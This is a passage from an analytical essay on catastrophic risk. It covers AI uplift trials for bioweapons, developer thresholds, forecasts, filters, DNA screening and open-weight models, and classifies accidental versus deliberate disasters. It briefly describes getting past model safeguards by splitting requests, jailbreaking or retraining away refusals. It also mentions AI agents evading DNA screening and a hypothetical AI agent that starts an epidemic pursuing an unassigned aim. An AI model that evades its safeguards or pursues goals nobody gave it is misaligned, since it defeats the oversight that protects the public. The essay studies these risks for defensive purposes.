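| Trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not given in the comparison | Planning | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Computer-based trial, 2026 | 57 novices | Digital biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the core tasks |

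AI has helped people much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. None of the laboratory trials supports a claim as strong as Kyle Chan's, in the same essay collection as Qi, that AI can help unsophisticated groups develop biological weapons "at an expert level".

The newest trial, published in November 2026 in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, is also one of the least informative. It tested whether Reflection's Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. It involved no laboratory work. The sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and the differences were not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial was too small to rule it out. The trial was also designed to compare the two models with each other, so it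 provides little evidence of how much either adds to an ordinary web search.

Trained users may be a bigger worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. No laboratory trial as large as the one by Hong and colleagues has tested such people. AI may also come to require less skill from its users. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, and that one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA correctly. A group with such a robot might need fewer people with laboratory skills, though someone would still have to buy the robot, supply it and notice when it went wrong.

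### How developers rate their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making existing weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed much like the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

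Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, Claude Fable is open to general users and has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer of these restrictions, for vetted users. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2.

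OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm. These ratings can be reasonable even though the laboratory trial found little uplift. The trial tested mid-2025 models, and a developer that waited for proof would add safeguards only after its models had become dangerous.

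A rating also depends on how the company words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a change that Anthropic made in May 2026. CB-2 had referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, and a model could greatly help a competent team without replacing such specialists.

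The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable. Companies can test only the tasks they have thought of, and a model might suddenly improve at an untested task that had been holding attackers back. The most realistic tests are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, and two new models came out during the eight-week trial.

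GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials about every six months. It also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The second recommendation is the better answer to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because it does not depend on anyone predicting the jump.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

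Nobody can run a trial of an actual attack, so the Forecasting Research Institute has asked people to estimate the risk. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached particular levels of ability, and again assuming that governments and companies had adopted particular safeguards.

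The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed another 77 people later that year, before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the second survey had different participants and a slightly broader definition of a disaster, but it suggests that people attach less importance to a test score once AI has achieved it, either because they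 have learned that the test was a poor guide or because they have got used to the score.

Parry, Williams and colleagues describe that second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Its participants, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, also predicted the laboratory trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

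Experts therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. These errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. The participants also disagreed with each other. In the second survey's first round, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so the median alone does not show how much they disagreed.

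Neither survey's headline figure separates deliberate attacks from accidents, and the second survey also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused. History suggests that accidents and medical research could make up much of the total. If the 1977 influenza pandemic came from a laboratory or vaccine trial and killed more than 100,000 people, there has been at least one such event in about 80 years, or roughly 1.2% a year. One event is far too little evidence to establish a rate, but 0.3% seems a little low for a figure that includes accidents.

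### Refusals, DNA orders and early detection

AI companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Benchmarks such as *BioTIER* (2026) measure how well models refuse. A good score on prepared questions is only partial evidence that a model would refuse a real attacker, because an attacker can split a project into separate requests, as the spies who used Claude Code did, or spend weeks looking for a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the safeguards.

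Filters also block legitimate work. Suppose users ask a million biology questions and ten come from attackers. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop nine of the attackers' questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced by about 85% the number of biology requests the model blocked. The model still refused riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Developers can also give vetted scientists separate access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and keep strict rules for everyone else. This approach depends on good vetting and offers little protection against a trusted scientist who turns to violence.

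Screening of DNA orders works at a later stage. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This protection applies regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. Attackers can go to suppliers that don't screen, so many specialists want governments to make screening compulsory. Screening would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, which did not need synthetic DNA, and would not stop a state that makes its own.

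AI may also weaken screening. Liu and colleagues' agents beat the median expert on three tasks, one of which was evading screening. Suppliers therefore have to keep testing their screening software against new models, and should check the customer as well as the sequence when they can.

The experts in the first forecasting survey thought that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, they put it at 0.4% if governments required DNA companies to screen customers and orders, and AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks. These are guesses about a combination of measures that nobody has tried, and the survey's summary does not show how much each measure contributes.

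If prevention fails, health services can still limit the harm. An infectious disease spreads over days or weeks, so governments have more time to respond than in a missile attack. Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially at first. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner has one-eighth as many cases. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, laboratories can look for new pathogens in waste water, and governments can stock protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly.

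These measures work equally well against natural outbreaks and accidents, so they are worth having even if the risk of an attack is at the bottom of the experts' range. They may also discourage some attackers, who have less reason to release a disease that doctors can contain. Threats of retaliation are weak here, as elsewhere, against attackers who are hard to identify or who welcome mass death. A state, however, also has to fear that a contagious disease will spread back to its own people.

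Governments find it hard to check whether others are developing biological weapons. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon notes that biological work lacks the large, distinctive facilities that make nuclear arms control easier, and that countries have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Chan proposes that the United States and China at least share information about people who try to misuse AI. That would help against groups both governments fear, but neither is likely to report its own military scientists.

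### The dispute over openly released models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer cannot see what users ask, close their accounts or recall the model if someone later discovers a danger. Those who want to restrict open release of the most capable models argue that open release removes nearly every safeguard an AI company has, so protection would depend mostly on DNA screening and public health.

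Supporters of open release reply that most users have good reasons to want these models. Scientists can examine them closely, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own computers, and poorer countries do not have to depend on a few foreign companies. Much of the relevant biology is already in textbooks and journals. The laboratory trial gives the supporters' case some support, since its models had no biology filters and still helped beginners only modestly.

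The disagreement is partly about what to compare a new model with. Supporters usually ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds given what people can already get. Reflection took this approach when it compared Beam with Kimi K3. If an attacker could switch to an equally capable model, withholding Beam would achieve little.

This question is fair for a single release but can mislead over a series of them. If each new open model were 10% more useful to an attacker than the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the latest model would be about 2.6 times as useful as the original. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would avoid this problem, but only if developers in different countries respected it. Otherwise attackers would choose the least restricted model, a practice Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

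Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute and Stanford researchers did with viruses that infect animals and plants. Retraining can remove a refusal quite easily, but teaching a model a subject it never learned takes more work. The protection is incomplete because a user with the right scientific papers could supply some of the missing knowledge. An expert group is much more likely than a beginner to have those papers.

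Keeping the most capable models closed may only delay wider access until open models reach the same level, perhaps some months later. The delay is much more useful if governments use it to make DNA screening compulsory and improve disease surveillance. Openly releasing a model that gives beginners little help is easy to defend on present evidence, but the case is much weaker for a model that could guide a trained person through laboratory work. No large trial has yet measured how close today's models are to doing that.

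## Cases that fall between categories

The three questions are whether anyone intended the act, whether they intended the catastrophic result, and whose intention it was. They have clear answers when one decision leads directly to a disaster. Many disasters, however, involve several people who act at different times and know different things, and one of them may intend harm while another makes a mistake.

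### A launch ordered on a false alarm

If wars are classified by what started the chain of events, a war that a president orders because of a false alarm is accidental, but this assumes that the president would not have attacked anyway. A president who had already decided to attack would have found another excuse, so that war is deliberate. An in-between case is a president who was 20% likely to strike that week without the alarm and 80% likely with it. If the alarm never makes a strike less likely, the probability that it made the difference to a strike that followed it is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 75%. That war was probably an accident, but nobody could be sure, even with a full record of the president's thinking.

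SIPRI also describes a broader group of nuclear wars that start through misperception or miscalculation. The trigger could be a malfunctioning warning system or a conventional strike that unintentionally damages the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The two can feel much the same to a leader deciding whether to launch.

### An officer who launches without orders

RAND and SIPRI both count unauthorised acts as accidental, although an officer who fires a nuclear missile without permission intends the act and probably the result. The third question is hard to answer in this case, because the officer works for the state that owns the missile but is not acting on its behalf.

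This could be called an accident because the country's leaders did not choose it and would want to tell the enemy so at once. But better sensors and maintenance would not stop a determined officer. Armed forces rely instead on coded locks, background checks and rules that require two people to act together, which also protect against intruders. For prevention, the officer is therefore closer to an outsider who takes over the system. If an officer misunderstands an order, however, the result is an accident. An AI system that pursued its own aims would be even harder to classify.

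An incident during the Cuban missile crisis shows how a single launch could have fit several categories. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain had lost contact with Moscow and, by some accounts, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, reportedly talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing and whether the captain needed further permission.

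If the submarine had fired, the American part would have been inadvertent, because the destroyers' crews did not know what they were threatening. The captain might have been acting without authorisation or using authority he already had.

### Retaliation decided in advance

Leaders sometimes give such authority deliberately through pre-delegation, permitting commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly did this in 1957 for cases in which commanders could not reach him. Headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington, so in the Pacific this could happen on an ordinary day. The admiral in charge passed the authority on to officers below him, some of whom regularly lost contact with Hawaii. The American public did not officially learn of Eisenhower's instructions until 1998.

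Delegation was meant to ensure that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president. The National Academies accept that it may strengthen deterrence but point out that it also makes unauthorised war more likely.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system served the same purpose. According to published accounts, which draw partly on former Soviet officers, the high command could switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff failed, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the nuclear forces. Soviet planners apparently considered a version with no crew and rejected it, so Perimeter was probably less automatic than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests.

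Under both arrangements, the leader decides in advance to retaliate if there is a nuclear attack. If the leaders are dead and nuclear bombs are falling, the retaliation is deliberate, just as it would be if a living leader ordered it. But the war is accidental if an earthquake and a communications failure are together mistaken for an attack, because the leader intended to retaliate only against a real one.

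The test works less well when the condition is true but badly written. Until October 1968, an American plan authorised a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing. The plan applied even if the attack was conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. A Soviet attack could therefore have led the United States to destroy China. By the three questions, this would be deliberate, because officials had approved that response. But it is hard to imagine a president choosing it while knowing who had attacked. President Lyndon Johnson approved a change that called for a limited response against the appropriate country.

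Software that carries out standing orders would have the same weakness. Its designers have to describe in advance when it should act, and whoever approved that description may not be there to reconsider.

### Brinkmanship

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose a leader wants a concession worth 10 units and thinks a nuclear war would mean a loss of 500. Nobody would believe a threat to start that war over the concession. But the leader might credibly do something that carries a 1% risk of war, such as sending warships close to the enemy's, because the expected loss is only five units. The enemy runs the same risk and may give way first.

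The risk grows if neither side gives way. After ten such moves, the chance of war is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, and the expected loss is about 48. That is almost five times what the leader stood to gain, even though each move looked worthwhile on its own.

If brinkmanship leads to war, the war counts as inadvertent under the three questions, because the leader intended the moves but not the war. The fit is awkward because in the usual inadvertent case the actor does not see the danger, and a warning from the other side might prevent the war. A leader engaged in brinkmanship sees the danger and is using it, so a clear warning about the enemy's thresholds might even help the leader decide how hard to push.

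Brinkmanship also gives states a reason to tolerate some risk of accidents. An alert that could not go wrong would put little pressure on a rival, so a government that relies on this kind of threat may not want its rival to believe an accident is impossible. If a sensor fault during the alert starts a war, calling the war simply an accident would leave out the government's decision to go on alert, which made the fault more dangerous.

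### An accident inside a weapons programme

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military biological facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged exhaust filter and that the next shift started the machinery before anyone replaced it.

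Nobody intended the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, so it was accidental, like the 2019 leak from the brucellosis vaccine plant in Lanzhou. But the Lanzhou plant made vaccine for animals, while the Sverdlovsk facility was producing anthrax as a weapon, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had ratified.

The label "accidental" suits an engineer who wants to prevent the next leak, but a diplomat would care more that the spores existed at all. The Soviet Union is not known to have used anthrax in war, so counting only attacks would miss the deaths the programme caused. Ending the programme would have removed the risk of both an attack and an accident. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but the programme also worked on smallpox, and a similar mistake with that virus could have started an epidemic.

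### Known risks and recklessness

Criminal law has a finer scale than the three questions. The American Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind. Applied to a laboratory director whose virus escapes, they would be:

- **Purpose:** The director wanted the virus to escape.
- **Knowledge:** The director was practically certain that it would.
- **Recklessness:** The director knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it.
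- **Negligence:** The director should have noticed the risk but did not.

The three questions concern only intention, so the reckless director falls in the same category as a careful one who was unlucky. Managers at Pirbright knew about the damaged pipework that later leaked foot-and-mouth virus, but the leak gets the same label as one from a new pipe that burst without warning. Recklessness also differs from brinkmanship, in which a leader needs the risk to frighten the other side. A reckless manager would be glad if the risk disappeared, because it is only a side effect of saving time or money.

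A small risk can become close to a certainty when somebody takes it many times. Suppose a commander approves attacks on 200 sites without updating the files, and each site has a 1% chance of having become civilian. The commander can reasonably expect any one file to be right, but the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The commander should therefore know that at least one attack will probably kill civilians, even without knowing which one.

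### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was far smaller in scale than a nuclear or biological catastrophe, but it shows how hard it can be to classify a mistake that people had a chance to prevent.

The school building had once been part of the naval base next door. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and gained its own entrances and a painted sports field. The New York Times (2026) reported a military inquiry's preliminary finding that officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

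Later reports made the mistake look less innocent. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 袁 (2026) writes that two military databases carried notices that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders disregarded the notices to save time. Analysts, under pressure to supply targets quickly, had updated the files on missile launchers and aircraft first.

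The answer to the first question is yes, because the officers meant to destroy that building. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) stresses that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, not collateral damage from an attack on the base. No public evidence shows that anyone meant to hit a school, so by the three questions the strike was inadvertent. It would be accidental if the chain started at the outdated file, or reckless, which is not on the four-part list, if the chain started at the decision to ignore the notices.

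A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had acted recklessly. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted "wilfully", a word the mission uses here to cover recklessness. Anzalone also writes that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. This is easy to misread as saying that it knew the building was a school, but recklessness requires only ignoring the risk that it was one.

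Just Security's March analysis applied a stricter test, under which a war crime requires intent and knowledge. According to the analysis, senior commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible under international law unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building. The notices CNN reported in July concerned Iranian targets in general, so they support a charge of recklessness better than one of knowledge.

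AI's role is less clear. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials initially told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the error. By September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed over-reliance on AI as well as old images and poor intelligence. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of that report by China's state broadcaster, adds that in 2019 an analyst had noted the site's new use in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

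In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its findings, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the November elections.

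The reporting is fairly consistent that the data were years old and that the military had information that could have corrected them. If the September account is right, some staff trusted AI to catch such errors, though AI did not create this one. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that looking for a single AI mistake is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures. Such a failure could be much more dangerous in a war with a nuclear power, where an outdated file might describe a nuclear missile base as a conventional one.

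### When nobody can yet tell accident from attack

People who have to respond to an incident act on what they believe happened, because they can't wait years for historians to settle its category. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and blamed an outdated map. China did not accept the explanation, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in Chinese cities, and Beijing suspended military contacts and arms-control talks with Washington. Even if the American explanation was true, China was responding to what looked like a deliberate attack.

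After a disaster, investigators may need to establish what happened, who was responsible and whether they meant it. With a nuclear missile, the first two are usually quick to establish, because satellites can detect the launch and show roughly where it came from within minutes. They cannot show whether the leader ordered it, an officer acted alone or a machine failed. A smuggled bomb is harder to trace because it has no flight path to track. Investigators would have to analyse the debris, which could take days or weeks, and they might still be unable to match it to a particular country's stocks.

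In biology, it can take years even to establish whether an outbreak was natural. The first patients usually look like victims of an ordinary outbreak, and the evidence may be gone by the time anyone suspects otherwise.

| Event | Early explanation | Later explanation | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning at NORAD, 1979 | Soviet attack | False alarm caused by training data | About six minutes to rule out an attack |
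| Salmonella in Oregon restaurants, 1984 | Careless food handlers | Deliberate poisoning by a religious group | About a year |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Foreign terrorists, in the view of many | A scientist at a US Army laboratory, though some experts doubt it | Nearly seven years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Contaminated meat | Leak from a weapons facility | Thirteen years until Moscow admitted it |
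| H1N1 influenza, 1977 | Natural return of an old virus | Vaccine trial or laboratory accident | Still unsettled after almost fifty years |

The Oregon case shows that a deliberate attack can also be mistaken for an accident. The group contaminated salad bars and made 751 people ill, partly to test whether it could keep voters away from a local election. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A more dangerous group could have used the extra time to attack again.

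During a disease outbreak, doctors can isolate and treat patients without knowing whether the disease came from an animal, a leak or an enemy, and the slower timetable lets a government put off any decision to retaliate. In a nuclear crisis, a leader may have to decide whether to retaliate before learning the cause. A false accusation is therefore more immediately dangerous in a nuclear crisis, although the slower timetable of an outbreak also gives a guilty government more time to destroy evidence.

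The suspect's own statement is weak evidence in both fields. A government that attacked on purpose has good reason to call it an accident, and one that had an accident may deny that anything happened. An explanation is more believable if it comes with an action that a guilty government would be reluctant to take. A state that fired a missile by mistake could visibly take the rest of its forces off alert. A state whose laboratory leaked could admit foreign inspectors and hand over its records. A state is unlikely to do either if it also has an illegal weapons programme to hide, as the Soviet Union did at Sverdlovsk.

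### Counting mixed cases

Mixed cases also make total risk harder to estimate. The National Academies warn that a single nuclear scenario may have features of several classes, and that anyone calculating overall risk has to account for the connections between them.

Suppose a simulation of 1,000 years of international politics produces ten nuclear wars, so the true risk in that world is 1% a year. Four teams each study one category and count every war that would not have happened without a cause of that kind.

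| What led to the war | Wars | Accidental | Inadvertent | Third-party | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misread conventional strike | 3 | – | 3 | – | – |
| A first strike that a leader chose | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| A false alarm in quiet times | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| A misread strike, then a false alarm | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| An outsider's forged video, then a false alarm | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
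| An alert meant to frighten the enemy, then a false alarm | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Each team has counted correctly, but their totals add up to 14, so anyone who adds the four estimates will put the annual risk at 1.4%, which is 40% too high. If every team instead leaves the mixed cases to another team, the totals add up to only six and the estimate falls to 0.6%, which is too low.

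The standard correction for two overlapping categories is to add their probabilities and subtract the probability that both apply. With four categories, the correction has to cover six possible pairs, as well as wars that belong to three or four categories at once. It is simpler to give each war one record that lists its causes in order. An analyst can then count the records to find the total risk and search them for any particular cause.

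The records also help in comparing remedies. Since every listed cause was necessary, eliminating false alarms would prevent five of the ten wars, and so would eliminating misread strikes. Doing both would prevent eight, because two of the wars needed both causes. A government that added the two benefits together would wrongly conclude that it had prevented all ten wars, when the two that began with first strikes leaders chose would still happen.

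Real analysts do not have a list of wars to count, and their estimates of each link in a chain may be little more than guesses. Recording the chain shows when two teams have included the same false alarm in their totals, though it does not make the guesses more accurate.

### Should the categories describe stages?

In mixed cases, the four categories may apply better to the stages of an event than to the whole. At Sverdlovsk, the weapons programme was deliberate, the missing filter was accidental, and the story about contaminated meat was a deliberate deception. Each stage had its own possible remedy, from arms control for the weapons programme to a better night-shift checklist for the filter.

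This approach also settles some arguments in which each side is describing a different moment. People who call Minab a mistake are usually talking about the belief that the building was still military, while those who call it a crime tend to mean the decision to attack without checking. Both descriptions can be accurate at once.

One objection is that stages have no natural size. An analyst could divide the Minab strike into three decisions or 300, and almost any large disaster would contain both deliberate and accidental acts. If every event had every label, the categories would no longer distinguish between events. Governments could also choose the stage that suits them. For example, a government that deliberately ignored a danger could talk only about the equipment that finally failed.

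A reasonable limit is to record only stages that somebody could have changed and without which the disaster would not have happened. People could still disagree, particularly about how far back to go, but this limit would exclude most of the 300 decisions. It would keep standing orders like Eisenhower's, because a president could have written them differently.

The second objection is that some decisions need a single answer, such as whether a president should retaliate against an attack. The president most urgently needs to know whether the other country's leaders chose to fire and are likely to fire again, which does not require a label for the whole event. A court would look at what each accused person knew, and an engineer would look for the part that failed. A single label is useful for a headline or a table of statistics, as long as the writer says which stage it describes.

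## Other classifications, and AI systems that act on their own

The four categories divide catastrophes by who intended what. Other writers on AI risk divide them by the pressures behind a decision, by the part of the system that failed, or by whether a person or a machine acted. Their schemes cover some dangers that the four categories miss, but most of these schemes merge cases that the four categories separate.

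### What the other schemes divide by

AI risks were usually split into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. One of their examples, which historians still dispute, is that Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced countries to mobilise for the First World War fast and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but they may have made the war more likely and larger.

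*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It matches these to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes respectively. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list, but adds a separate category for AI systems that people cannot control.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), bases its classification on recorded incidents instead of theory. It drew six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in a public database, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which comes from using a system in a particular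 setting, even if it works properly. Hoffmann separates harm by design from misuse because the developer wants the harm in the first case and only the user does in the second, so different people have to be stopped.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts risks by subject and by cause. Its causal scheme records the entity that acted (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. An outcome counts as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal, and that goal may be an AI system's.

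The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the wide adoption of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives each risk a profile on seven dimensions instead of a single label:

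- **Intent:** whether someone meant the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI did harm by succeeding at something or by failing.
- **Entity:** whether a human, an AI system or both acted.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent caused the harm or several did by interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm followed a simple chain or came from feedback and interacting failures, as in normal accident theory.
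- **Reach:** whether the harm fell on people outside the activity.
- **Order:** whether the harm was a direct effect or a knock-on one.

### Five cases in seven schemes

Every scheme treats a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus as some kind of intentional misuse. The schemes differ more over the following five cases:

- **Rushed software:** A state hurries AI warning software into service because its rival has done so. The software gives a false alarm and the leader launches.
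- **Misread strike:** Planners use AI to choose targets and hit a satellite without realising that it also warns of nuclear attack. The rival fires its missiles.
- **Planted data:** An outsider corrupts a warning network to start a war.
- **Slow dependence:** Over decades, officials lose the ability to run food and power supplies without AI. A breakdown then kills millions.
- **Unassigned aim:** An AI agent starts an epidemic while pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

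The schemes' authors did not classify these exact cases, so the placements below are inferences from their definitions.

| Scheme | Rushed software | Misread strike | Planted data | Slow dependence | Unassigned aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | Accidental | Inadvertent | Third-party exploitation | No clear place | Disputed |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident and structure | Structure | Misuse | Structure | Accident |
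| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race and organisational risk | AI race | Malicious use | AI race | Rogue AI |
| Hoffmann | AI failure and oversight failure | Integration harm | Attack on an AI system | Integration harm, though seldom recorded | AI failure |
| MIT repository | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, before or after deployment | Mixed, unintentional, after deployment | AI, intentional, before or after deployment |
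| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | No close match | Malicious use | Systemic risk | Malfunction |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Unintentional, AI fails | Unintentional, non-linear, knock-on | Intentional, human | Unintentional, many agents, non-linear | Intent varies, AI succeeds |

Of the schemes discussed here, only the four categories have separate names for an accident and an intentional act that crosses a line the actor did not see. The other schemes usually class the misread strike as unintentional or structural. The distinction is useful in practice because accidents and intentional acts of this kind need different remedies.

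Most of the schemes also put the outsider who corrupts a system in the same category as the owner who uses it to kill; Hoffmann's is the exception. "Misuse" is an odd word for a government firing its own nuclear weapons as their designers planned. Hoffmann's "harm by design", which includes military targeting systems, describes this better.

The seven dimensions are flexible, but the paper's own profiles are narrower than they need to be. It classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional and human because it mainly covers whether AI could help someone build a weapon, which an AI company needs to know before releasing a model. But a missile launched on a false alarm or a laboratory leak does not fit that profile. The paper puts a war that grows out of an AI race under geopolitical risk, which it classifies as unintentional. Nuclear risk is therefore split across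 at least two of its headings.

The same paper mentions an older scheme that sorts by accountability and includes "willful indifference", which would cover the recklessness that the four categories leave out.

### Competitive pressure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural pressure with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched it off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

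The crash counts as an accident under the three questions. That is correct, but it leaves out why the brake was switched off. Better engineers might have built a less sensitive brake, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

The pressure between states can be harder to remove. Suppose two rivals can each test new warning software for a year or deploy it now. Each untested system raises the expected accident loss of each country by two units, since both would suffer in a nuclear war. A state that deploys alone also gains a military advantage worth three units, at its rival's expense.

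| | Rival tests | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **This state tests** | 0 | −5 |
| **This state deploys now** | +1 | −4 |

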